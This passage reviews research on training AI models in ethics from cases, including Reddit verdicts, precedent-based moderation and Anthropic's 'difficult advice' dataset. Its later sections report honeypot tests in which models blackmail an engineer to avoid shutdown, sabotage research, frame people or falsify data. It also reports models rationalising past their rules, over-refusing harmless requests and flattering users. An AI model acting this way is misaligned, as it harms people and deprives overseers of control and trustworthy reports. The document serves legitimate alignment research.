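A more serious limitation is that voters hear only one side. Suppose the nurse who gave the double dose posts her own account: "AITA for asking a coworker not to report a tiny mix-up?" She might say that the patient was fine and that the coworker has never liked her, but leave out the earlier warning on her record. Voters can ask for more information, but only about 2% of votes do. NTA is nearly twice as common as YTA, which may be because posters tell their stories in their own favour, or because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to ask. Either way, a model trained on the votes would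 learn to side with whoever is telling the story, and chatbots already tend to agree with their users too readily.

Some of the stories may be invented. In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues collected 13,576 cases from 28 Reddit forums, including some on legal and professional problems. They assume that most are true but admit that some may be exaggerated or "completely made up". An invented story can still be useful for training if the verdict fits the facts as told, but it lacks the main advantage of a real case over a hypothetical, which is that the details come from real life.

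Anonymity makes lying easy, but it may also make people's judgements more honest, because they have no interviewer to impress. It can also encourage cruelty. Developers who like the stories but distrust the votes can collect new verdicts on them, and some expert workshops have used Reddit posts as starting cases for this reason.

The right to reuse the posts is a separate problem. In its ethics statement, *Scruples* warns against applying one community's norms to another but doesn't discuss whether the posters agreed to take part. Since the dataset uses each post's original text, it may contain details that the poster later removed. The partners, parents and colleagues in the stories had even less say in being included. On the project's GitHub page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the trained models on request and the Norm Bank to anyone who fills out a form, but the form doesn't establish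 that the posters consented. Before training a commercial model, a developer would have to check Reddit's terms as well as the dataset's licence.

### The same story told differently

A model that has learned to judge conduct should give the same verdict however someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested this on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways and asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) for about 129,000 verdicts in all. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

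In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed the way they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as that friends took the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Told in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Told in the third person | 27.3% |
| The model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
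| The instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The model gets the story with no instructions | 55.0% |

Models also give inconsistent verdicts on unedited posts. When the researchers submitted each original post three times, the verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average. They conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than this random variation. That is true on average, but GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits and was inconsistent on only 3.9% of the unedited posts.

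Changing the narrator's perspective had a larger effect. The third-person version changed the most verdicts, but most of that effect also appeared when the story stayed in the first person and lost only the forum's phrases and abbreviations. The models may therefore be responding to the forum's style as much as to the point of view. A post that looks like r/AmItheAsshole may prompt the kind of verdict the forum usually gives, as one would expect from models trained on a lot of Reddit text.

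In one post, a man hesitates to make his girlfriend a cup of tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Overall, narrators who defended themselves got slightly more blame. This may not be a mistake, because a narrator who denies doing anything wrong reveals something about his attitude, and human voters might react the same way. The third-person versions are better evidence of a fault, because they were meant to leave the facts unchanged.

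How the question is asked seems to matter even more, but the table exaggerates this effect. For the last three rows, the researchers used 100 posts with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. "The other person is wrong" is by far the most common verdict, both on the forum and from the models, and also the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a much higher proportion of borderline cases. The 55% for free advice also depends on how another model sorted each reply into a category. When two people sorted 100 of these replies, they agreed on only 66%.

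The direction of the change is still worrying. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with the standard instructions, but in 9.2% when they simply received the story, as a chatbot usually does. Many of the replies to the story alone offered sympathy and practical advice. A model could therefore match the forum's votes in a test and still reassure nearly everyone who asks it for help. Models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test.

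Even text irrelevant to the story can affect a verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before 500 situations from the Norm Bank. Compared with no description, an unpleasant one raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave to the verdict "wrong" by 48 percentage points. The descriptions also shifted verdicts on 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, but in no consistent direction. Three of the four models tested were small, and all of the models in both studies are now old, so current models may be less affected.

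Developers could use both methods to make training data as well as tests. They could include several versions of each story, told by different people and in different styles, all with the same verdict. For the tea story, one version should come from the girlfriend. If she adds facts that he left out, the verdict may have to change, and the model would then learn which differences between two accounts matter.

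## Case collections built by experts and the public together

On r/AmItheAsshole, the same people decide which facts matter and who was wrong. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed separating these jobs in *Case Repositories*. Experts name the facts that should affect the answer, a language model varies those facts to make new cases, and members of the public judge the results. OpenAI funded the work through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grant programme.

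Each scenario in this collection is a question somebody might ask a chatbot, and the verdict covers how the chatbot should respond, not whether the person asking has behaved well. The cases therefore offer less guidance on right and wrong than an ethics board's opinions, but they address a decision every chatbot developer has to make.

### One question becomes many

The researchers started with legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many of them from the forum r/legaladvice, and edited some to make them clearer or to protect the person asking. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Its games are free and have millions of users across the United States. It earns money from small in-game purchases, advertisements and selling users' data, which its terms of service disclose.

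In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed such questions in six online workshops, with three or four people in each. They were lawyers from the United States and Britain, apart from two American law students. The researchers showed them five kinds of answer, based on the ways OpenAI's models tended to respond:

| Kind of answer | What the game company's owner would read |
|---|---|
| Warning | This question may violate our content policy |
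| Refusal | Please consult a professional |
| General advice | Explain your data collection clearly in your terms of service |
| Specific advice | A federal law on children's privacy and a Californian privacy law may apply to you |
| Question in return | Are your games mainly for children? |

The experts were to call an answer appropriate if they would have no concerns about a member of the public reading it. They then explained which facts had influenced their choices and commented on one another's reasons. For the game company, they wanted to know whether it operates in states with privacy laws, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether any users are minors, what kind of data it collects and how it words its terms of service.

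GPT-4 used these factors to write new cases. The researchers gave it the original question, one factor and the number of versions to write. When asked for three versions that differed in what the advertisers do, it wrote one in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. More versions would give finer gradations.

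GPT-4 also changed the owner's question, which nobody had asked it to do. The original owner asks only what the legal strategy should include, while all three new owners ask specifically about privacy law and users' consent. Someone who has never thought about privacy may need a different answer from someone who asks about it. If the public rated the answers to the new versions differently, the reason might be the changed question rather than the advertisers.

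In the last step, crowdworkers see a case with all five answers. They rate each answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. They can also correct a case that makes no sense or lacks an important detail.

### What the experts know and what the public decides

An ordinary reader may not know that another law could apply if a few of the players are children. A lawyer knows this, but has no special authority on how cautious a chatbot should be with the public. Lawyers also stand to gain from the answer "consult a professional", and some of the workshop participants worried about AI taking over skilled work. Splitting the task between lawyers and the public uses the lawyers' knowledge without letting them set the policy alone.

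Asking experts for factors rather than verdicts also makes good use of their time, since a single factor, such as the users' age, can generate dozens of cases where a verdict settles only one. Because the new cases differ mainly in that factor, a change in the public's verdict shows where the factor starts to matter.

The method would suit the case of the nurse whose colleague gave a patient a double dose. Doctors could explain that the danger depends on the drug, the time since the dose and the patient's other illnesses. A model could write versions of the case that vary these factors, and the public could judge in which versions the nurse may give her colleague an hour to report the error herself.

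However, the public may be a poor judge of some answers. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that laypeople could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. If they favour it because it reads well, they will also give high ratings to fluent answers that overlook the children among the players. The experts in this process choose which facts to vary but do not check the public's verdicts.

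Feng and colleagues report no ratings from the public and no test of a model that uses the repository. They therefore have not tested their central assumption, that the experts' factors are the ones that change the public's verdicts. It would be easy to check, since ratings should change when minors appear in a case if minors matter as much as the lawyers think. Feng and colleagues were also still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, most of which dates from 2024, notes that nobody had yet trained a model with this approach.

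### Letting past cases decide

Two members of the same team did test a simpler use of cases. SIROCCO and ProEthica, the systems built on the engineers' opinions, find precedents and leave the verdict to a person. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, let the precedents settle the matter:

1. A program compares the embedding of the new case with those of past cases and retrieves the 15 closest.
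2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.
3. The program counts the verdicts of the selected precedents, and the most common one becomes the verdict on the new case.

If $S$ is the set of selected precedents and $v_i$ is the verdict in precedent $i$, the result is

$$\hat v = \arg\max_{v}\; \bigl|\{\, i \in S : v_i = v \,\}\bigr|.$$

In a tie, the verdict of the closest precedent wins. If nobody selects any precedents, the closest retrieved case decides.

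One comment in the study invited readers to join a chat group for a video game. Suppose a participant sees 15 similar comments and marks four as precedents, three of which moderators had removed. The program would then remove the invitation, even if the participant finds it harmless.

Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with the usual one, in which people read a list of rules and then decide. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to judge whether comments should stay up. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experience of online abuse, rated how toxic posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. A GPT-4 model did both tasks. A verdict on a comment counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done. A rating of a post counted as correct if it matched the average rating from earlier raters in the same group, rounded to a whole number.

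| Group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Have seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Have seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, but the human results for Reddit come from very few comments: ten for r/Coronavirus, 20 for r/Games and 30 for r/AmItheAsshole. Four of the five human comparisons are significant, but with *p*-values between 0.010 and 0.045, so the human results are promising but not conclusive. The evidence for GPT-4 is somewhat stronger, with *p*-values between 0.004 and 0.011.

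The rules were also at a disadvantage because both groups of toxicity raters received the same list, which could not reflect how people who have suffered abuse rate posts differently from people who haven't. The precedents contained this information because they included each group's own ratings. That is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce a group's judgements, but the test can't show that those judgements were good.

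### Why the precedents had to be binding

The participants who worked with precedents also gave their own final verdict, which could depart from the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where the full procedure did better than the rules, these verdicts were not detectably better than verdicts based on rules, even though the participants had read 15 relevant cases. One explanation is that people can ignore their opinion of two comments when asked whether the comments are alike, but fall back on it when asked for a verdict.

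On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points, and binding precedents made little difference. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because the forum's moderators are lenient and leave up even doubtful material, such as stories they think were made up. GPT-4 was tested only with binding precedents, because it assessed the past cases one at a time and all 15 together would not have fitted into a single prompt. It is therefore unknown whether a model also decides better when precedents are binding.

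The r/AmItheAsshole participants judged whether a comment should stay on the forum, not who was at fault in the stories, so the result isn't about moral judgement. Moderators remove comments for many reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as advertising or straying from the subject. Toxicity ratings are closer to ethics, since people are partly rating cruelty and contempt, but polite posts can recommend terrible things and some rude posts are justified. Moderators also see thousands of similar comments, whereas the nurse's dilemma has far fewer close precedents and much more at stake, so the gains may not carry over to cases like hers.

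### Written rules against examples

A larger study from September 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues), found no such advantage for examples. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four equal parts: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as violations, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

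The models used either a written policy of about 3,000 words or a set of labelled examples, with ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. A high score means a model found most of the harmful posts and raised few false alarms.

| Model | Random posts: policy | Random posts: examples | Lookalikes: policy | Lookalikes: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
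| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so the small differences there mean little. Both methods easily beat Bluesky's own system, which scored 0.22 on the random posts. But when given examples, the models had to process all the example posts, including their images, with each query. This made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower than with the full policy, and labelling the posts with Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 cost about three times as much.

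The scores in the table are for *typical* examples, the posts closest to the average for their label. Majumdar and colleagues also tried choosing the examples most similar to the new post, as a lawyer looking for precedents would. This worked much worse, and the models wrongly labelled many posts as violations, especially as rude.

The choice of examples may explain this. The close matches all came from posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the safe examples came from verified organisations. A coarse but harmless joke would therefore appear beside many similar posts marked as violations and none that Bluesky had let through. Chen and Zhang, by contrast, retrieved both kept and removed comments. Their precedents also came from the same judges as the answer key, whereas the Bluesky examples used the verdicts of Bluesky's service, and the researchers rejected those verdicts for 16% of the labelled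 posts. The models could also overrule the examples. Chen and Zhang's participants could do the same when they gave free verdicts, which were no better than the rules.

Mazzoni and Failla's *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), from the following month, supports this explanation. It reused the Bluesky posts, with captions in place of the images, to test Jev, a model that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text. Showing Jev the five most similar posts, with the researchers' verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. Close matches can evidently help if they include both outcomes, at least with this model.

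Mazzoni and Failla also tested rules and precedents together, which is probably what most developers would want. Jev had to name the exact rule that a message broke or say that it broke none:

| Test | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| A wider range of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |

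On the Facebook policy, Jev did about as well (52.5%) when it was given no rules and the precedents were labelled with meaningless codes instead of rule names. It had fewer rules to choose from in that version, which made the task easier, but it must have relied mostly on similarities between messages. Precedents help a model only if it can recognize what they have in common with the new case. A second model, Laya, gained 9 points on the Facebook policy but only 1.4 in the wider range of communities, and it lost 1.4 in the six large ones.

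The closest evidence on training comes from a study of refusals of dangerous requests, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model following a rule against helping with any cyberattack would refuse a teacher who wants students to attack a simple practice website. They fine-tuned two small models on 500 requests with written reasoning. In one version the reasoning drew on long, detailed safety rules, and in the other it drew on a brief general rule with illustrative cases.

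Before training, LLaMA-3-8B complied with 44.4% of harmful requests that an attacker had disguised. Training on the rule-based reasoning reduced this to 38.0%, and training on the case-based reasoning to 30.5%. For the other model, Deepthought-8B, the figures were 84.0%, 79.9% and 78.6%, so adding cases made little difference. Both models were also more helpful with harmless requests after the case-based training than after the rule-based training. But Jin and colleagues also used much shorter rules in the version with cases, so some of the benefit may have come from dropping the long rules. These seemed to make the models refuse harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

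### Why a principle may need cases

Some of these studies suggest that cases help, but they don't explain why cases should add anything to a well-written rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay by the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo, offers an explanation from legal theory. It appeared in May 2026, after Caputo had begun working with the team behind the case repository.

The argument starts with the claim that principles are vague. A developer who tells a model to be "just" can't predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, because the model gets the word's meaning from its training text. Researchers at Anthropic had the same worry about the principle of doing what is "good for humanity". Models that followed it behaved fairly well, but the researchers warned that it left the AI to interpret what was good, and that the interpretation would depend on language, culture and era.

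Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but perhaps not bicycles or ambulances. A longer rule could list these, but the added words would also be unclear in some cases. Courts decide the unclear cases one at a time, and each decision makes the rule a little more definite. McLaren treated the engineers' code similarly, letting the ethics board's decisions define "danger to the public".

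Cases also make agreement easier, because people can accept a verdict, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. A utilitarian and a believer in strict duties can both say that the nurse must alert a doctor. People may also agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults without settling why. By contrast, a written principle chosen by majority vote applies to everyone who uses the model, including those who voted against it.

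Lawyers and theologians of the 14th to 17th centuries called this kind of moral reasoning *casuistry*. A casuist studies the circumstances of a doubtful case and compares it with clear ones, instead of deducing the answer from a theory. Some medical ethicists still recommend the method because it connects abstract principles to actual patients. But it has had a bad reputation for centuries, and critics such as Adam Smith rejected it. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, casuistry is open to manipulation. Someone who can choose the comparison can usually find one that excuses what they already want to do.

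### Who decides that two cases are alike?

Sunstein concedes that any two cases have countless similarities and differences. The case of the pharmacist with the wrongly packed tablets is like the nurse's because somebody wants to hide an error, but unlike it because nobody has been put in danger. Deciding which of these facts should count more requires a view about honesty and harm, which the precedents can't supply. An embedding measures likeness by patterns in language, so people who use one have still accepted a judgement about which similarities count, perhaps without noticing.

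The case repository relies on experts to judge which details of a case matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this excludes everyone else's view of what matters before the public has any say. In a hospital case, for example, a manager might list the drug, the dose and the patient's condition, while a union representative would add that the colleague involved was on her sixth night shift in a row. The essay suggests instead letting a language model vary the cases freely and seeing which changes alter people's verdicts.

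The objection is stronger for ethics than for law. Lawyers know whether a child among the players brings another law into force, and a vote would not change the answer. But a manager has no special authority on whether exhaustion excuses a nurse, because that is a moral question. The proposed remedy also has a weakness, since a model can't vary everything and its training text determines what it does vary. Others can at least read and dispute the experts' list. A developer could keep that list and let members of the public add to it.

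Precedents also conflict. Suppose an engineer's managers ignore her warning about a cracked dam, and a program retrieves three of the ethics board's opinions. In one the board left the decision to management, in another it recognised a right but no duty to protest, and in the third it found a duty to report. A majority vote would allow her to stay silent. The vote gives the right answer only if someone first excludes the two cases in which nobody was in danger, and deciding to exclude them already answers the ethical question. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that such a conflict would call for more deliberation in law, whereas their program only counts votes.

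A further objection is that precedents preserve old mistakes. Treating precedents as binding assumes that the past decisions were sound, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved cases may reproduce earlier inconsistency or bias. A system bound by the engineers' older opinions would still condemn competitive bidding. Sunstein replies that principles can do worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Sunstein blames a very general principle, the public welfare, which the court did not test against more modest principles drawn from similar cases. He may be right about how the court went wrong, but its decision then became a precedent itself.

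Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium* offers a way to correct both. People compare their principles with their verdicts on particular cases, and where the two conflict they revise whichever seems less secure, until the two agree. For example, the rule "always report a colleague's mistake" looks sound, but it needs revising if the mistake is a misspelt name on a form. With competitive bidding, the verdicts should have been revised, because they conflicted with clients' right to know what they would pay. This process is harder to automate than a vote because neither principles nor precedents are binding.

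*Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes something similar for AI. Members of the public would choose principles such as fairness, and a model would write cases that test them. People would then say whether each outcome was fair, and why. When people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict, the developer could treat it as a fixed point for the model to reason from. The essay also proposes ranking some principles above others, with protection for minorities among the highest, so that a majority's verdicts can't simply override them. Nobody has tested the full proposal, and it would require far more of the public than rating five answers from 1 to 5.

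Some developers already use cases to write rules. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes 19 online workshops in which OpenAI and outside researchers worked with nine American experts in clinical mental health. The experts grouped examples of users' questions and drafted policies for how a model should respond to them. Other developers write a constitution first and then have a model generate cases from it.

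## Dilemmas written by AI from a company's principles: Anthropic's advice dataset

Anthropic's researchers had Claude turn parts of the company's constitution into dilemmas, each written as a message from someone asking a chatbot for help. The person has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or getting around someone's supervision. Claude also wrote the answers. Kutasov and colleagues call the collection the "difficult advice" dataset.

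The 2026 version of the constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), who later rebuilt the dataset for smaller models, give these figures in *Constitutional adapters*. The cases are normative data based on one company's standard.

The researchers wanted to change how Claude itself behaves more than to improve its advice. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* had described simulations in which models from many developers blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. The simulations let Claude act on its own, for instance by sending emails. They suspect that in situations the safety training hadn't covered, Claude fell back on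 what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

### From a section of the constitution to a rewritten answer

The dataset took six steps:

1. The researchers split the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Claude invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high. One was about settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
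3. Claude drafted the user's message, along with the background instructions that a company might give its chatbot.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and made it more realistic.
5. Claude answered the message, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. A fresh copy of Claude read the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Suppose that the section is about respecting human oversight. In step 3, Claude might write a message that begins "Hello, I am Margaret, the senior night nurse on a 24-bed surgical ward" and continues with three tidy paragraphs on hospital policy. Real users seldom introduce themselves by name or explain so much, and step 4 is there to correct this. The invented message might become:

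> Two of us have to sign for every morphine dose and at night the second nurse is always busy. People wait half an hour in pain. If we both sign the sheet at the start of the shift nobody waits. How do I do that without the audit picking it up?

Step 5 could produce this first answer: "I'd advise against signing in advance. It breaks hospital policy and could cost you your registration. Talk to your manager about staffing."

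After step 6 it might read: "Half an hour is too long to leave someone in pain, so this needs fixing. But the second signature is there because a tired nurse can miss her own mistake, and signing before the dose is given means nobody has checked it. Signing early would also hide the delays from the people who could end them. Tonight, you could ring the site manager whenever you can't find a second nurse, and write down how long each patient waits. A week of those records would give you a good argument for letting nurses from the next ward countersign."

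Both answers give the same verdict, but the first rests on hospital policy and the nurse's career, while the second explains what the signature is for. The second answer also applies almost word for word to an AI agent that could finish a task sooner by filling in a safety log in advance. The first offers such an agent little guidance, because it has no professional registration to lose.

### What the training did to Claude Sonnet 4

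Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect with three *honeypots*, simulations that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the blackmail test, the AI's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the AI threatens to expose him. The second test checks whether the AI sabotages research, and the third whether it frames somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

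| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

In one of the transcripts behind the 15% result, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It declines in a sentence or two and returns to its work. In a transcript from the reasoned set, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data after an unfair comparison. It agrees the comparison is unfair, explains why falsifying the data would be deception, and decides to object through the proper channels. In all these datasets, the reasoning appears in the visible answer because the researchers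 had switched off the model's private thinking.

The advice dataset matched the best of these results with about one twenty-eighth of the text. If its conversations were as long as those in Lowet and Kurzeja's version, it contained only about 1,200.

Most of the benefit depended on the last step. Misconduct was 1% with the complete dataset, but 19% without the rewriting of the answers in step 6, barely better than with no training at all. Without the rewriting of the user's messages in step 4, it was 2%, a difference from the complete dataset that is within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues describe the drop from 19% to 1% as a 19-fold reduction. That ratio would halve if the true rate with the complete dataset were 2%, but the gap would still be large, at 17 percentage points instead of 18.

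Rewriting made a surprisingly large difference for the advice. Without it, extra instructions brought the reasoned honeypot transcripts to 3% but left the advice at 19%. Perhaps a model trained on examples close to the test can do well by imitating the actions in them, whereas the advice is so different from the test that only its reasoning can carry over. This is a guess, since the two sets of instructions also differed.

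### Advice to a person as a test of carry-over

A model trained on honeypots may just learn to recognise them. An AI with a goal, a threat to shut it down and a compromising email make a distinctive combination, so a model could easily learn to do nothing drastic when they appear together. A model that had learned only this would pass the tests but might still falsify a log in an ordinary office.

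The advice conversations don't offer that shortcut, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only writes a reply, with no emails to send or files to alter. If training on them still reduces misconduct in the honeypots, the model must have learned something more general than the set-up.

However, the advice differed from the tests more in form than in subject. The researchers gave Claude a short description of the behaviour that worried them, an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests", and had it pick out relevant principles before inventing the scenarios. The dataset therefore targeted the same failure as the tests. A fairer trial of carry-over would generate the cases without that description. Lowet and Kurzeja, who used the same wording, note that it also concentrates the principles on oversight, honesty and self-interest. A model would learn little from them about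 how to divide an inheritance or when to forgive a friend.

The separate audits are more persuasive because they covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of the models trained on the small and large honeypot sets. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. This comparison is only supporting evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

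### How much was due to the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the best reasoned transcripts were produced with extra instructions to be "deeply opposed to deception", keep to established rules, argue openly against unjust ones and leave final decisions to humans, so they also taught the model which values should take priority. A developer could isolate the effect of the reasons by cutting the explanations from the finished transcripts and leaving the decisions unchanged.

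The filtering experiment suggests that good actions are hard to identify. The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with Anthropic's *preference model*, an AI that scores answers during reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than checking only that the AI had resisted the temptation. They believe the preference model was as poor as Claude at judging proper conduct in these situations.

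A later Anthropic experiment, summarised in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, gives cleaner evidence that teaching a model to state reasons can change its behaviour. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state principles from the constitution when it reflected on a conversation afterwards, but did not train its behaviour in the conversation itself. Its dishonesty on a test of fabrication still fell from 25% to 7%, and rose again to 22% when they suppressed the concepts that the training had strengthened inside the model.

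### Documents, stories and Model Spec Midtraining

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared directly with the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and the starting model had very little other training. This training used far more text than the advice dataset, with over 300 million tokens in the largest sets. Its benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and Anthropic found that the methods work best together.

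*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026) makes training on the documents a separate stage. The model is first trained on documents that discuss its *model spec*, the developer's description of how it should behave, and then on example answers. According to the newsletter, this reduced misconduct on the agentic tests from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. Fine-tuning without the documents reduced it to 14%.

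The method also addresses the problem that a model could draw many different lessons from one verdict. In the morphine case, the right advice could teach a model to protect safety checks or to keep users out of trouble with their employers. Li and colleagues found that models trained on identical example answers generalise differently, in line with the spec. A document that explains the purpose of checks should therefore make the first lesson more likely.

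Li and colleagues also compared a spec of bare rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. The explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse breaking it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger found no such benefit in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on each of three constitutions with the same five rules. The first contained no reasons for the rules, the second contained only the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third contained a justification based on American interests. The models behaved similarly on tests of honesty and misconduct.

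This is weaker evidence against giving reasons than it looks. The third constitution's reason for forbidding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, but few people would say that is why harming somebody is wrong. Each constitution also had only one full training run.

Their second finding, which applies to any training on principles, is that a model with an incentive to break a rule it knows may reason its way around it. In a further experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three learned to do it, and they argued that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". After the same rewards, the original gpt-oss-20b argued this way for 34% of its harmful answers. The model whose constitution gave no reasons made excuses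 about as often as the other two, so the reasons weren't the cause.

Two other studies found that training on documents has limited effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used about 340 million tokens of text about AIs that behave well. After further training, it found no consistent improvement over text about AIs that behave badly, and the blackmail test was one of the few exceptions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes. The model followed the charter 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. When 2% of its later training examples favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Both studies tested documents rather than advice, and nobody seems to have tested whether the advice dataset's effects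 survive later training examples that conflict with it.

### Claude writes the question and the answer

None of the six steps needs a human judge. Claude writes the dilemma, answers it and checks whether the answer fits the constitution. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data and was then trained on it. The researchers chose not to use the more capable Claude Opus 4 to write the data because it was more prone to misconduct.

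A model can still improve this way. Claude writes better advice when it has the relevant section of the constitution and a second attempt at the answer, and the training teaches it to write that well without them. But the training can't give Claude an understanding it lacks. If Claude misreads a section, it may build the misreading into the scenario, repeat it in the answer and approve it in the rewrite. The preference model's failure shows that this is a practical worry, since an AI judge that shared the writer's misreading could not correct it.

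AI-written cases also resemble one another. In Lowet and Kurzeja's version, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, a third of the chatbot instructions began with the label "Deployment context:" until the researchers limited such phrases. They kept 1,960 of 4,000 planned scenarios. Most of the others were lost because Claude refused to write the message, or because the text mentioned real AI products, named personas or used stock phrases. Claude also scored the remaining conversations for consistency with the constitution, and each needed at least 9 out of 10. Like the filtering in ETHICS, this raises the apparent agreement by discarding doubtful cases, but here the scores come only from the model.

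By contrast, the engineers' ethics board started with particular disputes and used them to work out what its Code meant. A case that Claude writes from a principle can show how the principle applies, but it is less likely to reveal that the principle is wrong or incomplete, because Claude invented the facts to suit it. A cheap safeguard would be to have nurses, engineers and ethicists judge a sample of the scenarios without seeing Claude's answers. Where they disagreed with Claude, the developer would learn whether the answer or the constitution was at fault.

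### Attempts to repeat the result

Lowet and Kurzeja come closest to an outside replication. They followed the advice recipe to produce 5 million tokens and added 40 million tokens of stories. They trained small add-ons for open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, they had Claude produce a second collection in almost the same way, but from a handbook on careful work. This collection covered topics such as gardening and home repair and contained no ethics.

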